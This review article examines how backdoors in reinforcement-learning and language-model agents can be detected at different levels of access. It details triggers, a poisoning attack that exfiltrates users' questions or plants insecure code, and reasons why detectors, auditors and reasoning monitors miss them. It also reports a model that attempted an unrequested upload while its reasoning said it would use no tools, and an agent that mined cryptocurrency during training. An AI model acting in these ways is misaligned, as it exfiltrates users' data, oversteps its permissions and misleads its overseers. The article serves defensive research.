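A robot that did 1,000 harmless jobs a week could therefore raise 49 false alarms a week and still be consistent with the trial. This bound is optimistic, because episodes of the same task are not independent. If a detector accepts or rejects whole tasks, as Deep SVDD appears to have done in simulation, the trial amounts to two observations, and the upper bound on the share of new tasks that would set off the alarm rises to 78%.

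### A post-hoc comparison

*TMT* repeatedly calls its simulated comparison "post hoc", a term for analysis chosen after seeing the data. The choice of thresholds, settings or episodes may then favour the new method, even unintentionally. The researchers also adapted all ten baselines themselves, including four that came from work on image or language models. The gap between TMT and the baselines is therefore less certain than the finding that several detectors failed on unfamiliar tasks, which SAFE also reported in milder form.

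The results may depend on which three tasks supplied the reference data. *SAFE* averaged its results over three random splits of the tasks into familiar and unfamiliar, whereas *TMT* gives a single figure for each condition. With three different tasks, RND's score of 0.189 might have been much higher or even lower.

None of the three payloads was gradual. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists drift over time as a separate effect of backdoors, alongside disruption and hijacking. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called SilentDrift, in which small errors build up as the arm approaches an object. Each error could be smaller than the normal variation between episodes, so this payload would be harder for RND to detect than one that sends the arm to the wrong side of the table, even on familiar tasks.

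## What querying or opening the agent adds

A log cannot reveal a dormant backdoor in an agent that otherwise behaves exactly like a clean one, but an investigator with query access can test possible triggers. Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker that the attacker won't use until the owner has accepted the robot. Ordinary shifts before then will not expose the backdoor. An owner who tries stickers in twelve colours, including yellow, on each of forty shelves will find it within 480 tests, although the hard part is knowing to try stickers.

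### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, there are far too many possibilities to try by hand. *PolicyCleanse*, published in 2023, automated the search for agents in two-player contests. It trains a second agent to play against the suspect one and rewards it for the suspect agent's losses. The second agent moves for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. Because a triggered agent takes time to fail, the second agent then stands still for 50 steps while the method adds up the suspect agent's reward.

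For humanoids, the search succeeds if the suspect agent falls. For ants, it succeeds if the loss x is an extreme outlier compared with 500 reference runs:

(x − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation) ≥ 4

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a reference value from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations.

The researchers tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each contest. They found damaging moves for every backdoored agent and for none of the clean ones, but only by repeating the search from different random starting conditions. In the hardest case, with ants, 11.6% of searches succeeded. If searches were independent, an owner would need 38 searches for a 99% chance of at least one success. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card.

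The perfect separation is weaker evidence of backdoor detection than it looks. In three of the four contests, the backdoored agents had recurrent networks and the clean ones had no memory, so the groups differed in more than the backdoor. In the fourth, Sumo, the backdoored agents often failed after almost any unusual move by the opponent, so the search may partly have been detecting fragile agents.

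### Tree search over sequences of moves

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) replaces the trained opponent with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method that many game-playing programs use. Each node of the tree is a situation, and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. The defender needs a simulator but not the agent's weights or any clean data. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the current situation and follow the tree down to a node that needs a new move.
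2. Choose the opponent's next move. With a fixed probability, pick any move at random. Otherwise, pick at random from the moves that are closer to the best one found so far at that node than to any other move tried there.
3. Let the suspect agent respond, and run the simulation to a fixed depth.
4. Score the move by how much reward the agent loses, and update the scores of the moves that led to it.
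5. When the budget runs out, replay the highest-scoring sequences and keep those that reliably cause a failure.

The update in step 4 is

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the agent's reward after the opponent makes move a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The maximum is over the moves a′ tried in s′. Using the maximum instead of the average prevents harmless sequences from hiding a single disastrous one.

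The researchers built ten backdoored agents for each environment. Two environments were the races between ants and between humanoids. The third was a simulated mobile network, in which the agent assigns phones to base stations and sets their power, and the trigger is a pattern of signals from one phone. They divided the network agents by how readily the trigger worked. Each method ran from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed:

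| Agent | Search depth | What counts as a trigger | Random moves | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 steps | Loss is an extreme outlier | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 10 | Agent falls | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger works readily | 10 | Another phone loses a stable connection | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately | 10 | Same | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
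| Network, rarely | 10 | Same | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The percentages are the share of searches that found at least one trigger, not the share of agents caught. At a 73.5% success rate, three independent searches would have a 98% chance of finding a trigger. But the rate varied considerably between agents in that group, so repeating the search would help less with a difficult agent. The same searches found no triggers in clean agents.

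Random moves did about as well as *PolicyCleanse* against the ants, which suggests that the ants' backdoors were easy to set off by accident. For humanoids, *Plan2Cleanse* reports an average of 46 environment steps per trigger, or fewer than five sequences of ten moves. That figure is puzzlingly low given that random moves usually failed after 1,000 episodes, so it probably leaves out some of the simulation.

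### Payloads and triggers that a search can miss

Both methods work only if the payload reduces the agent's return or causes an event that the defender has defined in advance. The reward need not be detailed, since *Plan2Cleanse* still found triggers in nearly all searches of the ant and humanoid agents when the only reward was for winning or losing. But if the payload is a slight detour past a chosen shelf, the defender must already suspect detours to tell the search to look for them.

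Smaller effects are harder to find even when the payload reduces performance. In the mobile network, both methods had more trouble with phones close to a base station, where strong normal signals masked the trigger's effect. *PolicyCleanse* also showed that a payload that degrades performance slowly can escape its search, although this payload did less damage than the original.

Tree search works well for finding a secret sequence when a partly correct sequence does some harm, because the score then shows which moves to refine. With the ten-move combination lock described earlier, the robot behaves normally until the last correct move, so every wrong sequence gets an ordinary score and the search can only guess. If each episode tries one of the 1,048,576 sequences, a budget of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1% chance of success. *Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that rare triggers may go undiscovered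 and recommends repeating the search with different seeds. Even all 500 seeds together would have only a 38% chance of finding this sequence, and no feasible search can forge the digital signature that triggers a cryptographic backdoor.

The backdoors in these experiments were easier to find because the agents had learned them by imitation and responded to more than the exact trigger. The triggers that *Plan2Cleanse* found for humanoids were only 32% closer to the true trigger than ordinary behaviour was, and those for ants were 21% closer, measured by the straight-line distance between move sequences. The paper presents this as confirmation that the search recovers the true backdoor, but it also shows that many different sequences set the backdoor off. A backdoor hard-coded as an exact rule responds only to the exact trigger, and *PolicyCleanse* did no better than guessing against such backdoors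 in Guo and Huang's tests.

How much a failed search should reassure the owner therefore depends on the kind of backdoor they suspect. If they think there is a 5% chance that the agent has a backdoor that one search would find 73.5% of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower their estimate to 1.4%. If they instead suspect a ten-move lock, their estimate should stay at almost exactly 5%. A successful search doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because agents can acquire damaging weaknesses without any attacker.

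### Working backwards from one activation

Query access is much more useful once the backdoor has been triggered. After the robot's one trip into a closed aisle, the trigger could be any of 1,023 conjunctions of ten features, and a passive observer has to wait for more activations to narrow them down. An investigator who can restage the scene needs only ten tests, each with one feature removed. If the robot behaves normally without a feature, that feature is part of the trigger.

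Checking ten features whose absence might matter takes ten more tests, and checking for a trigger spread over the last twelve steps takes 120 tests. The method assumes that the trigger is a conjunction and that the investigator can change one feature without changing the others. If the payload is random, the investigator has to repeat each test.

*Plan2Cleanse* uses a similar method to locate patches in Atari games. It divides the screen into 49 squares, paints over each in turn, and checks whether the agent's action changes. If exactly one square changes the action in a frame, that square gets a vote. The researchers tested four patch designs on 1,000 frames each, with the patch in about a tenth of the frames. There were between 15 and 64 votes for each design, and 70% to 94% of them went to the correct square.

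They also showed the patch to a clean agent, a control missing from Guo and Huang's main comparison. Only 18 frames counted, and no square got more than nine votes. This is good evidence that the method was detecting the backdoor's response and not just an odd-looking patch. An exact-match rule shouldn't defeat the method, because painting over the patch switches the rule off. However, the method can't find a dormant backdoor, because the patch has to be in the frames already.

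*Plan2Cleanse* also reports that an attempt to reproduce SHINE's Atari results, using the official code and advice from SHINE's first author, did not match the published performance. SHINE's reported results should therefore be treated with some caution.

Queries cannot distinguish between mechanisms that respond identically. The investigator has to open the agent to tell whether the behaviour comes from a backdoor in the weights or a separate line of code.

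### Reading activations

Internal access can also help with triggers that look ordinary from outside. When Vyas and colleagues tried Bharti and colleagues' method on the missing-tile trigger in Breakout, the method failed and took several days to compute, longer than training the agent. They then investigated whether such a trigger stands out more clearly in the agent's activations.

They tested this in a version of Ashcraft and Karra's LavaWorld rather than in Breakout, again with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. Many of the 256 neurons they examined had significantly different activations when the cross was in view than when the goal was.

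The detector learns the normal activation range of each of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes. It then flags a new episode if too many activations fall outside those ranges. The best version, which used the 2nd and 98th percentiles as limits, flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. The highest AUC was 0.98. If one episode in 1,000 were triggered, about 3% of the episodes flagged by the best version would be triggered ones.

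The detector learns only from clean episodes, but Vyas and colleagues picked the best of 720 combinations of limits and thresholds by comparing how they did on triggered episodes. An owner who had never seen the trigger couldn't choose this way. The experiment also used only one backdoored agent. A clean agent might also respond unusually to a rare cross of lava, and comparing the cross with the goal doesn't rule this out. The evidence is broader for TMT, which also reads a policy's internal values and worked against three attacks on robots doing unfamiliar tasks.

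### Using the agent's own value estimates

Many agents train with a *value network*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or action. Chen and colleagues use it in BIRD to look for a backdoor before it is triggered. An attacker who falsifies rewards during training teaches the value network that triggered situations are good. BIRD therefore searches for a change Δ to the agent's observations that maximizes the average of

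Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

where Q is the value network's estimate for the action that policy π chooses when it sees s + Δ. The search favours small, compact changes, since most patch triggers are small and compact.

BIRD then adds Δ to the agent's observations in a clean environment and measures the reward the agent really earns:

φ = (average reward with Δ − average reward without Δ) / largest possible difference

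In a backdoored agent, Δ should make the estimated value rise and the real reward collapse. In a clean agent, the real reward should rise or stay about the same. BIRD reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine scenarios. BIRD's F1 score was 1.0 in Space Invaders and in one version of a cooperative combat game, 0.909 in Q*bert and 0.667 in You Shall Not Pass. With five policies of each kind, a score of 0.909 means that BIRD detected all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean policy. Labelling all ten policies as backdoored would also score 0.667.

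The Space Invaders results also suggest that BIRD can classify the same policy differently from one search to the next. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with different triggers but the same five clean policies. The F1 scores imply that BIRD wrongly flagged no clean policies in the test with the original trigger, one in the test with a circular trigger and two in the test with a larger square. BIRD tests each policy separately, so changing the backdoored policies should not have affected its results on the clean ones.

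Because the threshold is strict, the method detects a payload only if it ruins the agent's performance. The method also depends on getting the right value network. A vendor doesn't need one to run the finished policy, and Chen and colleagues recognise that an attacker could supply a harmless one instead. A hard-coded rule added beside a clean agent would probably also escape detection, because the value network would never have learned that the trigger was good.

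### Detectors trained on other agents

Another approach is to train a detector on many agents that somebody has already labelled clean or backdoored. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Acharya, Zhou and colleagues used the agent's estimates of *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average choice. Their method calculates a *Jacobian*, a table of how much each estimate changes when each part of the observation changes slightly:

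Jᵢₖ = ∂Aᵢ / ∂xₖ

Here Aᵢ is the i-th estimate and xₖ is the k-th part of the observation. A backdoor may make the estimates unusually sensitive to the parts that can contain the trigger. A second classifier learns from labelled agents which patterns of sensitivity indicate a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues report that the method succeeded on two sets of lava-world agents from the TrojAI programme, but they consider the training it requires impractical for most users.

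The programme ran the largest tests of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how its test team built the agents. The team trained each backdoored agent partly in the ordinary environment and partly in a version with the trigger and altered rewards. In Colorful Memory, for example, an agent that had seen the trigger earned 1 − R where it would normally have earned R, so choosing the wrong object earned the higher reward. The best mixture of the two versions varied with the environment and the trigger.

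Competing research teams then submitted detectors that scored whole agents:

| Environment | Agents | Detectors that met the performance threshold | Their mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages exclude weaker detectors, so they overstate how well a typical submission did. They are still strong evidence that a poisoned agent's weights often reveal a dormant backdoor.

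One of the programme's methods shows how simple such a detector can be. It puts all of a network's weights in a list T and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

The detector learns the coefficients w and b from labelled models, using only the 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its behaviour, so one version sorts the weights first to remove the effect of that order.

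Detectors made more mistakes on agents that performed better. In Colorful Memory, they averaged 94.9% accuracy on agents with lower rewards in ordinary episodes and 85.4% on those with higher rewards. Attackers would presumably release their best agents, so the overall averages may overstate real-world accuracy. Some agents were also much harder to classify than others. Judging from the figures for one trigger pattern in Colorful Memory, 12 of the 17 detectors misclassified the same agent.

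Each score comes from a separate round with its own agents, so the results don't show that a detector trained in one environment works in another. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found that methods for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing, and that adapting them took considerable work. A classifier that reads a fixed list of weights must be changed before it can accept a network of a different size.

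Few operators have labelled examples of backdoored agents. They could train their own, but Vyas and colleagues needed 60 million frames for each lava-world agent, so 300 agents would take 18 billion. An operator with enough compute for that could train a clean agent and would have little need for the suspect one.

### Which questions each level of access can answer

The table gives the most relevant result for each question at each level of access.

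| Access | Is there a dormant backdoor? | Is a backdoor firing now? | What is the trigger or mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions only | No better than guessing if the trigger never appears and the agent otherwise behaves like a clean one | PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88. RND's AUC for GoBA fell from 0.97 on familiar tasks to 0.19 on unfamiliar ones | One activation with ten features leaves 1,023 possible conjunctions. Different mechanisms can produce identical logs |
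| Action probabilities as well | Yu and colleagues claim detectable drift, but their contest results all involve triggered episodes | BehaviorGuard's AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 in three contests | BehaviorGuard raises an alarm without identifying the trigger |
| Queries | *Plan2Cleanse* succeeded in 73.5% to 99.7% of searches for learned backdoors. A ten-move lock would defeat almost every search | STRIP's AUROC was 0.90 for learned patch backdoors and 0.48 for hard-coded ones | Ten staged tests can isolate a conjunction of ten features after one activation. Mechanisms that respond identically remain indistinguishable |
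| Weights, activations or value estimates | Qualifying TrojAI detectors had mean AUCs of 0.947 to 0.989. Cryptographic backdoors can remain hidden | Vyas and colleagues flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones | BIRD can reconstruct some triggers from a poisoned value network. A separate rule is visible in the code unless the attacker has obfuscated it |

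## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Some of the text is for the user, and some consists of *tool calls*, commands that other software carries out, such as running a program or contacting a website. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models, according to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can compromise these models through tampered training data or tampered copies of a model. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes this threat to coding agents.

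### Transcripts as trajectories

The agent's transcript serves as its trajectory, with the user's messages and tool results as observations and the agent's own messages and tool calls as actions. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, an episode starts with a question, which the model answers either directly or after making one tool call and reading the result.

At each step the model can read the whole conversation so far, so a trigger can take effect long after it appears. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that enter at one stage of an agent's planning, memory or tool use and persist through several intermediate states.

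One advantage of a transcript over the robot logs in the TMT experiments is that it normally includes the instruction. If a user asks a maths question and the agent contacts an unknown server, an observer can see without statistics that the task didn't require it.

However, normal behaviour is harder to define for a language-model agent than for one that plays a game. A Breakout agent chooses among a few moves in the same game every time, while a coding agent may get a different task every hour, and downloading a file can be routine in one task and alarming in the next. Detectors that learned from three robot tasks often failed on seven others, and a coding agent's tasks vary much more than those robot tasks did.

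Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is another output of the same policy, so it may not reveal what caused the action. An attacker who can train a payload into a model can also train it to write innocent-looking reasoning.

### A backdoor that raises the reward

Lai and colleagues used a few tampered examples to plant a backdoor in a model during an early training stage, where the model learns to imitate written answers. The backdoor made the model send the user's question to an attacker's server, which they call an *oracle*, and the server sent back the correct answer. They then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, without tampering with the questions, rewards or training software.

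Before reinforcement learning, the models called the oracle in 0% to 0.2% of responses. Afterwards, they did so in 40% to 98% of responses to the kinds of question used in training and 13% to 30% of responses to questions from other datasets. The two main models were Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. The *advantage* of answer i is

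Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose the model writes four answers. The first calls the oracle and earns a reward of 1, while the other three are wrong and earn 0. The first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes oracle calls more likely. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero. Training therefore reinforces the backdoor most on questions that the model can't answer reliably without the oracle.

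Training can reinforce the call only if the agent already makes it occasionally. With fewer tampered examples, 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor.

In one run, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as the share of responses with an oracle call rose from 2% to 97%. Partway through, the model called the oracle 53% of the time and was right 80% of the time. Assuming every call led to a correct answer, it got about 57% of the other questions right, so most of its improvement came from the oracle. Lai and colleagues also argue from timing, since they found that calls had a higher advantage from about step 80 of another run, before calls became common. But they report no calls in the first 144 steps of that run, so there would be no data for calculating that advantage, which makes the accuracy figures better evidence.

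This payload defeats detectors that look for failure, such as SHINE, PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse and BIRD, because it raises the reward. An owner watching the scores would conclude that training was going well. The payload does harm by sending the attacker a copy of the user's question, which the reward doesn't measure.

### Triggered versions and hidden payloads

Lai and colleagues also built versions with an in-distribution trigger, an instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct answer, which is common in multiple-choice tests. After training, Qwen3-8B called the oracle on about 30% of held-out questions with the trigger and on none without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 73% and 7%.

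They argue that a trigger hides the backdoor from anyone who checks transcripts at random. This is doubtful for the Claude version, because at a rate of 7%, a random sample of 50 untriggered transcripts would have a 97% chance of containing at least one call. Training can also amplify the backdoor only if the trigger appears often during reinforcement learning, so the training transcripts will contain many activations. The Qwen version would be much harder to find after release if users rarely wrote the trigger phrase.

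A second kind of payload leaves no suspicious tool call, only insecure code that would look like an ordinary programming mistake to someone reading the transcript. The oracle added an example of insecure code to each correct answer, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy both. Lai and colleagues found that by the end of training, when the model answered new programming requests without calling the oracle, 72% of its responses contained the same flaw, up from 6%. A model without the backdoor stayed at 2%.

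### What the automated auditors found

Lai and colleagues tested whether existing tools would detect the oracle calls in training transcripts. They ran Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, on 409 responses from the Claude run, a 1% sample. It flagged 13, none of which was an oracle call.

They then gave Claude Haiku, as an auditor, a user's prompt and the model's response, and it replied "suspicious" or "not suspicious" with a one-sentence reason. They revised its instructions several times to reduce false alarms. With the best version, it flagged 22 responses in a 1% sample, and one was a real oracle call. Its *precision*, the share of flags that were correct, was 4.5%. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 23%.

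Precision also depends on how common the calls were. If 4.5% of the sampled responses had contained one, flagging responses at random would have achieved the same precision. Lai and colleagues don't report that share or the number of calls the auditor missed, so the auditor's detection rate is unknown.

The failure is surprising because the auditor was told to flag requests to outside servers that weren't part of the task, and its instructions mentioned `curl`, the command the backdoor used. A text search for `curl` would have found the calls. The result is therefore evidence against this auditor, a small model, and not against using transcripts to detect backdoors. Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably notice the `curl` calls.

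A rule against contacting unknown servers would work well for maths questions, but it would raise many more false alarms for a coding agent that has to download software from dozens of places. It would also miss the insecure code.

### Pooling many answers about a known trigger

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, detect a much fainter effect by pooling evidence from many queries. Their auditor wants to know whether a company trains its model on customers' private documents. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker is present, gives better feedback to answers that contain an unusual pattern, such as a series of emoji. If the company trains on those documents, the model in effect acquires a harmless backdoor and becomes slightly more likely to write the pattern when it sees the marker.

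With m for the pattern, the auditor's score for a model is the average, over many documents, of

log p(m | document with marker) − log p(m | same document without it)

For each of two datasets, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz trained 50 models on the documents and 50 without them. In the first dataset, the marker made the pattern about 8% more likely (an effect of about 0.08). The AUROC was 0.756 for the first dataset and 0.762 for the second. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the auditor caught 67% and 60% of the models trained on the documents, respectively.

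This auditor reads probabilities instead of waiting for the pattern to appear. If the pattern normally appeared in 1% of answers, an 8% increase would raise that to 1.08%. An auditor who saw only the answers would need at least 80,000 of them to detect this increase with error rates of 5%, by the inequality used earlier for the warehouse robot.

Pooling also can't remove differences between training runs. In the first dataset, the AUROC and detection rate together imply that the models the auditor missed scored no higher, on the whole, than models that hadn't trained on documents, so asking the missed models more questions would probably not have exposed them.

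The auditor had planted the trigger and knew both the marker and the pattern, so the problem was easier than finding an attacker's backdoor. An investigator who had to try 1,000 possible markers, with a 10% false-alarm rate for each, would expect about 100 false alarms from a clean model. Detection also required the markers to appear in about 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%.

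### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, an unexplained action by a publicly available model raised the same questions outside a controlled experiment. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), which reports Cohere's account, notes that Cohere is a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba's models.

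Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere asked Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string, but failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools, so a monitor that relied on that reasoning would not have predicted the attempt.

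Reuters reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions in Cohere's tests, and that Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. The next day, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had still not commented or answered questions from two other news outlets.

When Cohere reran the prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule. One normal run is weak evidence against a backdoor, since a backdoor that fired on half of the runs with that prompt would still produce a normal run half the time.

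The transcript clearly shows that the model tried to do something its user hadn't requested, but not why. Researchers whose views Bot Mutiny summarises thought the behaviour was more likely to be left over from training than to be espionage. Lai and colleagues describe an earlier case of strange network activity with no known attacker. During reinforcement learning, ROME, another Alibaba agent, opened a hidden network connection and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The training monitors missed this, but firewall alerts later exposed it.

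### What the 64 replays tested

*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (Check Point, 2026) describes how the security company investigated by replaying part of the transcript. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) explains that Check Point gave the model the recorded text up to the point in the upload command after the test string but before the destination, and let it complete the command 64 times. The completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid and some apparently on the local machine.

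The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, which is strong evidence against a backdoor that sends data to one fixed address in this situation. No host can have appeared more than 13 times, whereas a backdoor that used the attacker's server 90% of the time would have produced that host about 58 times. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) adds that the address in the original attempt didn't exist, although somebody else could have claimed it later. An attacker who wanted to collect data would normally use an address that already worked.

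Check Point also replayed the transcript from an earlier point, where the model was checking whether the machine had two download tools, `curl` and `wget`. Swapping their order changed how often the model then wrote a network command with `curl`. This sensitivity to an incidental detail fits a confused agent continuing a familiar pattern. But a trained backdoor can also respond to details that merely resemble its trigger, so this test is weaker evidence against a backdoor than the varied destinations are.

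Neither test could, in general, distinguish a backdoored agent from a confused one. Wes points out that both tests began after the model had started a tool call, so they couldn't measure how often it makes an unrequested upload or what leads it to start one. A backdoor that taught the model only to start uploading files, and not where to send them, could produce the same 52 hosts.

A more informative test would start from the original task. If that task led to an upload in 1% of runs, 300 fresh runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Investigators could then change one part of the prompt at a time to find out what raised the rate. If the rate were one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs for the same chance.
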